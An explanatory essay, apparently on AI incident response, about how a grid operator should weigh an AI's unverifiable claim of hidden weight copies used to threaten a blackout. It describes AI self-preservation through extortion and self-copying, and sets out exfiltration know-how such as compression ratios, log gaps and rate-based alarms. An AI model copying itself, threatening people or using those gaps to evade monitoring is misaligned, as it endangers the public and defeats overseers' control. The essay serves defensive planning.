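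Suppose somebody was 90% sure that Iraq had weapons, and thought inspectors had a 40% chance of finding nothing if it did and were certain to find nothing if it didn't. Finding nothing should have lowered that person's confidence to 78%, so a reasonable person could have remained fairly sure and been wrong. But many officials treated the empty sites as proof that Iraq was good at hiding things. Finding weapons would also have counted against Iraq, so by that reasoning no inspection could have cleared it.

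Saddam also had a reason to leave some doubt. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he wanted Iran, which he had fought in the 1980s, to think that he might still have chemical weapons. He was trying to convince the United Nations that the weapons were gone without convincing Iran, and the ambiguity that protected him from Iran also increased suspicion that he still had them. Some of his own generals thought that other units had chemical weapons, and were shocked when he told them shortly before the 2003 war that there were none. Intercepting an honest conversation between these generals would have misled the Americans.

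An AI that has no copies but has been vague about them for years could end up in Iraq's position, unable to prove that it has none. Its developer could too. If engineers copied the weights to a dozen test servers and later deleted the copies without keeping a record, the developer couldn't show what had happened to each one, and an investigator might count the missing copies as hidden. Deleting them in front of a witness would have taken little effort at the time.

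### Counting missiles without finding them

An AI that proves it has a hidden copy may help the operator find that copy. American planners faced a version of this problem in the late 1970s, when they wanted to hide missiles from a Soviet attack but arms-control agreements required each side to let the other count its missiles.

In 1979, President Carter approved their solution, which was to build 200 missiles of a new type, the MX, and 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters. Special vehicles would visit every shelter, leaving the missile in one and dummies in the others, so that nobody watching could tell where the missile was. To be sure of destroying a missile, the Soviet Union would have to hit every shelter in its cluster. With 2,300 warheads, enough for half of the shelters, it could expect to destroy only about half of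 the missiles, even if every warhead worked.

The planners intended Soviet satellites to count the missiles like this:

1. Workers would assemble the missiles in a designated area that satellites could watch.
2. Each missile would travel to its cluster along a designated route.
3. Once it was inside, crews would block the entrance to the cluster with a barrier of earth, so that no other missile could go in or out without being seen.
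4. Removable panels in the shelter roofs would allow satellites to check that the cluster held only one missile.

The fourth step shows how hard it is to count missiles without also locating them. If 22 shelters are visibly empty, the missile must be in the remaining one. Crews would therefore have to reshuffle the missile and the dummies afterwards, and opening many clusters at once would be risky.

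The rest of the method avoids this problem because the observer watches the entrance to each cluster, counting the missiles that go in and subtracting those that come out. This works only if there is a single entrance and the observer has watched it from the beginning, so the United States had to cooperate by assembling its missiles where satellites could watch, building the barriers and opening the roofs. If it had secretly built extra missiles and found some unseen way into the clusters, it would have had 4,400 empty shelters to put them in.

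President Reagan cancelled the shelter plan in October 1981, partly because of opposition in Nevada and Utah. As a result, nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have trusted the count.

A developer could use a similar method for its official backups. It could declare a group of servers, send each copy in through one monitored connection, and let inspectors keep a tally without learning which server held which copy. But unlike a missile, a set of weights can be sent elsewhere and still remain where it was. Any number of copies could leave through a single unmonitored connection without changing the inspectors' count of the copies inside.

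The method would also be of little use to an AI that wanted to prove it had a hidden copy. The AI would first have to tell the operator which servers to watch, and the operator could then switch them all off. The United States could reveal the shelters in its plan because the Soviet Union would have had to use a nuclear warhead to destroy each one. An operator with the cloud company's help could disconnect 23 servers almost as easily as one.

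### Why these cases are not a fair sample

Five of these six cases involve a bluff, an exaggeration or a surprising recovery, which is partly why they are well known. Suppose half of all claims of hidden reserves are bluffs, and outsiders expose 40% of the bluffs but confirm only 10% of the true claims, because the owners of real reserves keep them secret. Out of 100 claims, a historian would find 20 exposed bluffs and 5 confirmed reserves, so it would look as though 80% of claims were bluffs. If successful bluffs are especially hard to detect, the historian would also underestimate how often bluffing works.

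Stories about survival have a similar bias, because reporters soon stop covering gangs that never return, while the comebacks of Emotet and Qakbot made news. Michael McPherson, a former FBI agent, told Dark Reading in 2024 that gangs hit by police raids had either failed to re-form or recovered on a smaller scale. He cited the ransomware gang Hive as one that had failed to re-form.

Even if these cases were a fair sample, an operator could not calculate a likelihood ratio from them, because nobody keeps a list of the gangs and governments that had no reserves and did not claim to have any.

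AIs differ from these actors in ways that could make hidden reserves easier or harder to keep and use. LockBit recovered slowly because it had to win back human affiliates, whereas a working copy of an AI would have the original's skills from the start. But LockBit could run its website on almost any cheap server, while a large model needs expensive hardware that a cloud company might notice. Satellites could find Soviet missiles because each one needed a launch pad and a railway line. An AI's weights may fit on a disk in a drawer, so a search that found nothing would be much weaker evidence of absence than it was in 1961.

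## How a defender should act on a claim it cannot verify

The grid operator has to decide how probable hidden copies are, and then what to do at that probability. People often treat these as one question. Some would ignore the AI because it can't prove it has copies, but that treats an unproven claim as a false one. Giving in because copies can't be ruled out treats a possibility as a certainty, and also assumes that giving in would be the right response if the copies were real.

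### Evidence the AI does not control

The operator should base its estimate on records that the AI could not have written or edited. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it singles out the dangers of an agent copying model weights or running a model where nobody is monitoring it. The guidance recommends keeping time-stamped logs that agents cannot tamper with, and having people, as well as models from outside the agent's family, check the key facts.

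Logs of who opened the weight files, and of what left the data centre, help to show whether the weights exist elsewhere. Computing bills help to show whether a copy is running, but would not reveal one that is only stored on a disk. Renting the 13 H100 processors that a terabyte of weights needs would cost nearly $19,000 a month, assuming $2 an hour each. Somebody has to pay that, perhaps without noticing, so the developer should look for unexplained charges on its own accounts and ask hosting companies to check theirs.

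Hosting companies and victims of break-ins may also report something, but often too late. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, gives three examples from 2026. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. If an operator has heard nothing by the first evening of a crisis, that is therefore very little evidence that the AI has no hidden copies.

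The starting probability should probably be lower than the 20% in the earlier examples. On October 9, Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) that AI systems had already broken into other organisations' computers and out of their own containment, but that full escape was still hypothetical. Because incidents are reported with a delay, the lack of known escapes is only moderately reassuring.

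### What outbound traffic can rule out

The most useful record may be how much data has left the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they used.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) consider a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, whose weights would take up 3.6 terabytes. Suppose the data centre's logs cover the whole time it has held these weights, and record 40 gigabytes of unexplained outbound traffic. That is about 1% of the weights, so that traffic cannot have contained a full, uncompressed copy.

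Compression weakens the bound. A copy needs at least *M* / *c* of traffic, where *M* is the size of the weights and *c* is how many times smaller they can be made and still be useful. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters about 16 times, and after some retraining it lost less than two percentage points on a test of general knowledge. At that ratio, the large model would still take up 225 gigabytes. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might compress 160 times, which would shrink the large model to 22.5 gigabytes, but they did not fully test whether a model compressed that much still works. An operator with 40 gigabytes of unexplained traffic should therefore call a copy unlikely rather than impossible.

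The bound is much weaker for small models. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in Palisade's tests, takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Companies often run models compressed to a quarter of their full size, and at that size it would easily fit in the unexplained 40 gigabytes.

Even for a large model, the bound has several gaps:

- Part of the log may be missing. A connection carrying 10 gigabits per second could move all 3.6 terabytes in 48 minutes, so losing an hour of records could be enough to remove the bound.
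- Somebody may have carried the weights out on a disk.
- The copy may have come from somewhere else that held the weights, such as the site where the developer trained the model.
- Traffic that seems to have an explanation may contain something else. On the assumptions Brown and colleagues use, a text service with 100 million daily users sends out about 3 terabytes a day, nearly the size of the whole model.

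Developers can narrow the last gap in advance. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends limiting outbound traffic and allowing a message to leave only if it matches an incoming request. It cites Anthropic as a company that already limits outbound traffic. Text compresses much better than weights, so a developer can set a tight limit without cutting off its customers.

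The developer should total the unexplained traffic over the whole period, including days when nothing looked unusual, rather than rely on the absence of an alarm. In the model in Caulfield's *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (2025), alarms respond to how fast data leaves rather than how much has left, and more sensitive alarms produce more false positives. This is a reason to doubt Večernji list's *AI se prvi put uspio sam kopirati na druga računala u testu*, which relayed a Guardian report on Palisade's test and said that moving a model of around 100 gigabytes would immediately attract the attention of security systems.

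The more gaps the logs have, the less a clean record should lower the estimated probability of hidden copies. Suppose the estimate starts at 20%, and 90% of data centres without hidden copies have clean records. If only 10% of data centres with hidden copies would have clean records, a clean record lowers the estimate to about 3%. If the logs are so patchy that 60% of them would, the estimate falls only to about 14%.

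The developer could also put a different hidden mark in the weights at each site. Brown and colleagues tested a mark that records when and where the developer made it, and found that it survived further training. They did not test whether somebody could remove it deliberately. If investigators found a copy, they could use the mark to identify which site it came from, but the mark would not help them find the copy.

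### When refusing costs less than conceding

The earlier examples assumed that an AI with copies always carries out its threat after a refusal, and that an AI without them never does. Neither is certain. An AI with copies might back down or fail, while an AI without them might expect to be deleted anyway, or wrongly believe that it has a backup. A more general rule is

cost of refusing = (*p* × *q*1 + (1 − *p*) × *q*0) × *D*.

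Here *p* is the probability that working copies exist, *q*1 is the chance of a blackout after a refusal if they do, *q*0 is the chance if they don't, and *D* is the damage from a blackout. The operator should refuse if the result is less than *C*, the cost of conceding. The two are equal when

*p* = (*C* / *D* − *q*0) / (*q*1 − *q*0).

With the illustrative values *D* = 100, *C* = 20, *q*1 = 0.5 and *q*0 = 0.05, the break-even probability is 0.15 / 0.45, or one third. In the earlier example where AIs with copies often kept quiet, the probability that the AI had copies was about 11% after it claimed to have them. The expected loss from refusing would then be about 10, half the loss from conceding. If the AI then passes a test with a likelihood ratio of 10, such as a careful survival test, the probability rises to about 56% and the expected loss from refusing rises to about 30. Conceding is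 now the better choice under the rule, although there is still a 44% chance that the AI has no copies.

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Break-even probability | Cost of refusing at 11% | Cost of refusing at 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 10 | 30 |
| Conceding costs 10 instead of 20 | 11% | 10 | 30 |
| A blackout does damage of 300 instead of 100 | 4% | 30 | 90 |
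| *q*1 is 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 18% | 14 | 52 |
| *q*1 is 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 100% | 7 | 13 |
| *q*0 is 0.15 instead of 0.05 | 14% | 19 | 34 |

If the operator is unsure whether a blackout would do damage of 100 or 300, its break-even point could be anywhere from 4% to 33%. Asking engineers how long the hospitals' generators would last might then help more than another test for copies. Whether copies exist also matters only if it changes what the AI is likely to do. If *q*1 and *q*0 were equal because the AI expected deletion and had nothing left to lose, the operator could ignore the question of copies but would still face a serious threat.

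### What happens after a concession

The rule treats a concession as a one-time loss that ends the matter. Official advice on ransomware gives reasons to doubt this. The Counter Ransomware Initiative (CRI), a coalition of governments, warns that paying does not guarantee that the incident will end or that the malicious software will be removed, and that it gives criminals money and a reason to continue. *Ransomware why paying up earns no credit* (2023), a summary of several governments' advice by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, adds that the attackers may target the same organisation again.

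After a concession, the AI could easily make another demand, because any hidden copies remain and it may still have access to the grid. If there is a 10% chance that it causes the blackout anyway, the expected loss from conceding rises by 10 and the break-even probability rises from 33% to 56%. If each concession instead has a 50% chance of leading to another demand of the same size, which the operator also meets, the expected total loss is 20 + 10 + 5 and so on, or 40. The operator should then refuse unless the probability of copies is above 78%.

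A 50% chance that the AI would come back for more may be too pessimistic. If AIs did so as rarely as the ransomware gangs that Meurs and colleagues studied (nine times in 119), the expected loss from conceding would rise only from 20 to about 22. But an AI making its first threat may care less about its reputation than a gang does. The AI could also try again the day after a refusal, unless the operator has removed its access by then.

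Conceding also makes bluffing more attractive to other AIs. On the earlier scale, an AI loses 20 by dropping its demand. If it loses another 5 when a bluff fails, bluffing is the better choice once defenders give in to more than 1 in 5 claims. If it loses another 20, they would have to give in to more than half. Defenders can therefore discourage bluffs by punishing the ones they expose, though this won't deter an AI that already expects deletion.

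If a developer conceded to a threat during training and then used the episode as training data, the model might also learn that threats work. National Law Review reports that the US guidance asks developers to recover from incidents during training in ways that don't reinforce the behaviour that caused them.

Other operators would suffer much of this harm, because they would face the later bluffs. A single operator may therefore do better by conceding even if operators as a group would do better by refusing, which is a reason for governments to get involved.

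### Responses between refusing and conceding

The operator also has options that lead to smaller losses than conceding or refusing outright. The table compares some of them, using the original numbers and one invented assumption for each.

| Response | Assumption | Expected cost at 11% | Expected cost at 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No other action | 10 | 30 |
| Concede | The AI keeps its word and makes no new demand | 20 | 20 |
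| Search, then decide | The search costs 4 and settles whether copies exist | 11 | 17 |
| Harden the grid, then refuse | Hardening costs 4 and cuts the damage from 100 to 40 | 8 | 16 |
| Concede partly | It costs 4 and halves the chance of a blackout | 9 | 19 |

Hardening does best in both columns. The operator could disable remote control of the most important equipment, put staff at substations, revoke the AI's passwords and get more fuel to the hospitals. If this cut the damage to 40, the expected loss from refusing would be at most 20 even if copies certainly existed, no more than the loss from conceding. The operator would then hardly need to know whether the AI was bluffing. Engineers would have to judge how much hardening is possible in a few days, and the remaining damage could be much greater than the figure in the table.

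A search is worth more when the operator is undecided. At 11%, the operator would refuse anyway, and a perfect search would save it only about 3, compared with 10 at the break-even point. Real searches can miss copies, so the table overstates the value of searching.

The search should also check who is making the threat. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran an exercise four times in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI or somebody else. A message supposedly from the AI could come from a criminal who has never had access to its weights and whose survival doesn't depend on the data centre.

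Delay gives the operator time to search and to harden its systems. Packaging Gateway's *NCSC and insurance industry issues ransomware guidance for UK firms* summarises official British advice that victims should not rush, because attackers use pressure to get quick payments. If each day of talks carries a 1% chance of a blackout, it adds 1 to the operator's expected loss. The hardening in the table lowers expected loss by 2 compared with refusing, the next simplest choice at 11%, and by 4 compared with conceding, the next simplest choice at 56%. It is therefore worth waiting up to two days for the hardening at 11% and up to four days at 56%.

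An AI that is bluffing today might use any delay to make a real copy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short period in which a capable AI is operating independently but is still vulnerable because it has not yet set up redundant infrastructure. An operator that thinks the AI may be in this period should restrict the data centre's outbound traffic before negotiating, even though this could provoke the AI.

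A partial concession can work if the AI's main motive is fear of deletion. The developer could promise to store the weights safely instead of deleting them, and still take away the AI's access to the grid. This gives the AI something to lose by causing a blackout, so it lowers *q*0 as well as *q*1. The concession still rewards a threat, and the AI may not believe the promise. Both problems would be smaller if the developer had offered the same terms to all its models beforehand, because an AI would then get them without making a threat.

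### Preparing for copies without paying for a claim

An operator can prepare for hidden copies and still refuse to concede, because the two decisions have different break-even points. Suppose that alerting hosting companies and drawing up a plan costs 1 and would prevent damage of 30 if copies exist. Preparing is then worthwhile if the probability of copies is above about 3%, whereas conceding is worthwhile only above 33%. At 11%, the operator should prepare but not concede.

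Preparing also avoids the main disadvantage of paying, because a bluffer gains nothing when a hosting company checks its accounts or an engineer installs a manual switch. These measures would help against human hackers too. An AI that sees the preparations might conclude that the operator believes its claim and press harder, but they also make its threat less effective.

### Should defenders ignore every unproven claim?

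The case for ignoring unproven claims is that a firm policy gives bluffers no reason to bluff and spares operators from judging probabilities under pressure from an AI that may be very persuasive. Such a policy can reduce total losses even if refusing is sometimes the wrong choice in a particular case. At a probability of 56%, the expected loss is 30 from refusing and 20 from conceding, so always refusing leads to lower total losses if it cuts the number of threats by more than a third.

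Nobody knows whether it would cut them by that much. Emailed threats cost almost nothing, so the few recipients who paid were apparently enough to keep the Armada Collective's copycats going. Every operator would have to follow the policy, and the AIs would have to believe that they would. An operator facing a very damaging blackout might abandon the policy at the last moment, and an AI could anticipate this.

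Official advice on extortion stops short of such a rule. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the insurance industry advise ransomware victims to consider alternatives to paying and to base their decision on the fullest possible understanding of the incident's impact, according to The Record's *UK insurance industry begins to acknowledge role in tackling ransomware*. These victims usually stand to lose data and money, so the advice may apply poorly to a threat against a power grid. Still, assessing the impact before deciding is close to the rule above.

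Refusing to make concessions in response to a bare claim seems sensible, but the operator should still weigh outside evidence. If the AI says it has copies and a hosting company then finds unexplained processors running a large model, the operator should become much more confident that copies exist, even if it gave the AI's claim little weight.

### Should they plan for the worst?

The opposite view is that some outcomes are too terrible to risk. If a blackout would do damage of 10,000 rather than 100, refusing carries an expected loss of about 1,000 at a probability of 11%, and conceding, with a loss of 20, looks much better.

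But at that level of damage, an operator who follows the rule has to concede even when certain that there are no copies, because a 5% chance of damage of 10,000 is still an expected loss of 500. Anyone who can name a large enough disaster could then demand almost anything. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. The calculation also leaves out the worst outcomes of conceding. An AI that keeps its access to the grid, and has learned that threats work, could later cause the same disaster or a bigger one. Once both choices carry some risk of catastrophe, the operator can't decide by its size alone and has to compare how likely it is under each choice.

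A defender can also do great harm by overreacting. An operator who shut down the grid to kill hidden copies would cause a blackout, possibly in response to a bluff. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns in its incident guidance that organisations may suspend far more of their systems than necessary if they can't tell how far an AI incident has spread.

Gruetzemacher plans for catastrophic cases but does not conclude that a defender should act on every alarming claim. He divides responses into three classes, the mildest of which stays within a single facility and includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The second includes shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network. The third is a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, which he says would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He would reserve this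 for imminent human disempowerment and require extremely high-confidence verification and authorisation from the highest political level.

He also admits that such verification may not come quickly. Insisting on it could therefore make a government act too late, but acting without it could cause a disaster over a bluff. He mainly recommends investing in resilience beforehand, such as food supplies, medicines and backup power. This would reduce the damage from an attack or an emergency shutdown, and he argues that it would also deter AIs by making a takeover harder to plan. This deterrent effect is untested, but the investment would be useful even without it.

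### What to settle before a threat arrives

An operator that first considers these choices during a threat will make them badly. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Participants in Smith and colleagues' exercise wanted a detailed plan before the crisis, along with stronger infrastructure and the ability to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if rogue AI agents really had spread as widely as in the scenario.

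The operator could agree with the developer and the government beforehand on who may disconnect the data centre, how much damage a blackout would do, and what evidence would justify each step. A bare claim might be enough for the first of Gruetzemacher's classes, since closer monitoring and revoked passwords cause little disruption. Shutting down another company's data centre should require outside evidence, such as a passed survival test or a hosting company's report. The scale of warning levels in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* could serve as a starting point. It lists strategic concealment and measurable harm at Level 4, and the failure of control mechanisms at Level 5.

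The plan should also cover passwords and connected services. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop noted that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use many tools and services. This is true whether or not the agent has copied itself.

Deciding when to stand down may be harder than deciding when to act. The US guidance advises developers not to restart agents until they have checked that monitoring, traffic limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the stronger controls would have caught the original incident. Gruetzemacher goes further and wants defenders to eliminate the threat before relaxing any containment, because a dormant copy could otherwise start up again.

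If nobody can check the claim, the operator may never know whether there was a threat. Gruetzemacher notes that leaving containment in place indefinitely would be safe, but thinks defenders are unlikely to accept the burden. How long to keep containment in place could differ for each measure. The operator can keep manual switches and tighter passwords for years at little expense. It can't keep a region's network disconnected for that long, so it needs to decide in advance how low the probability of hidden copies must fall before it reconnects.
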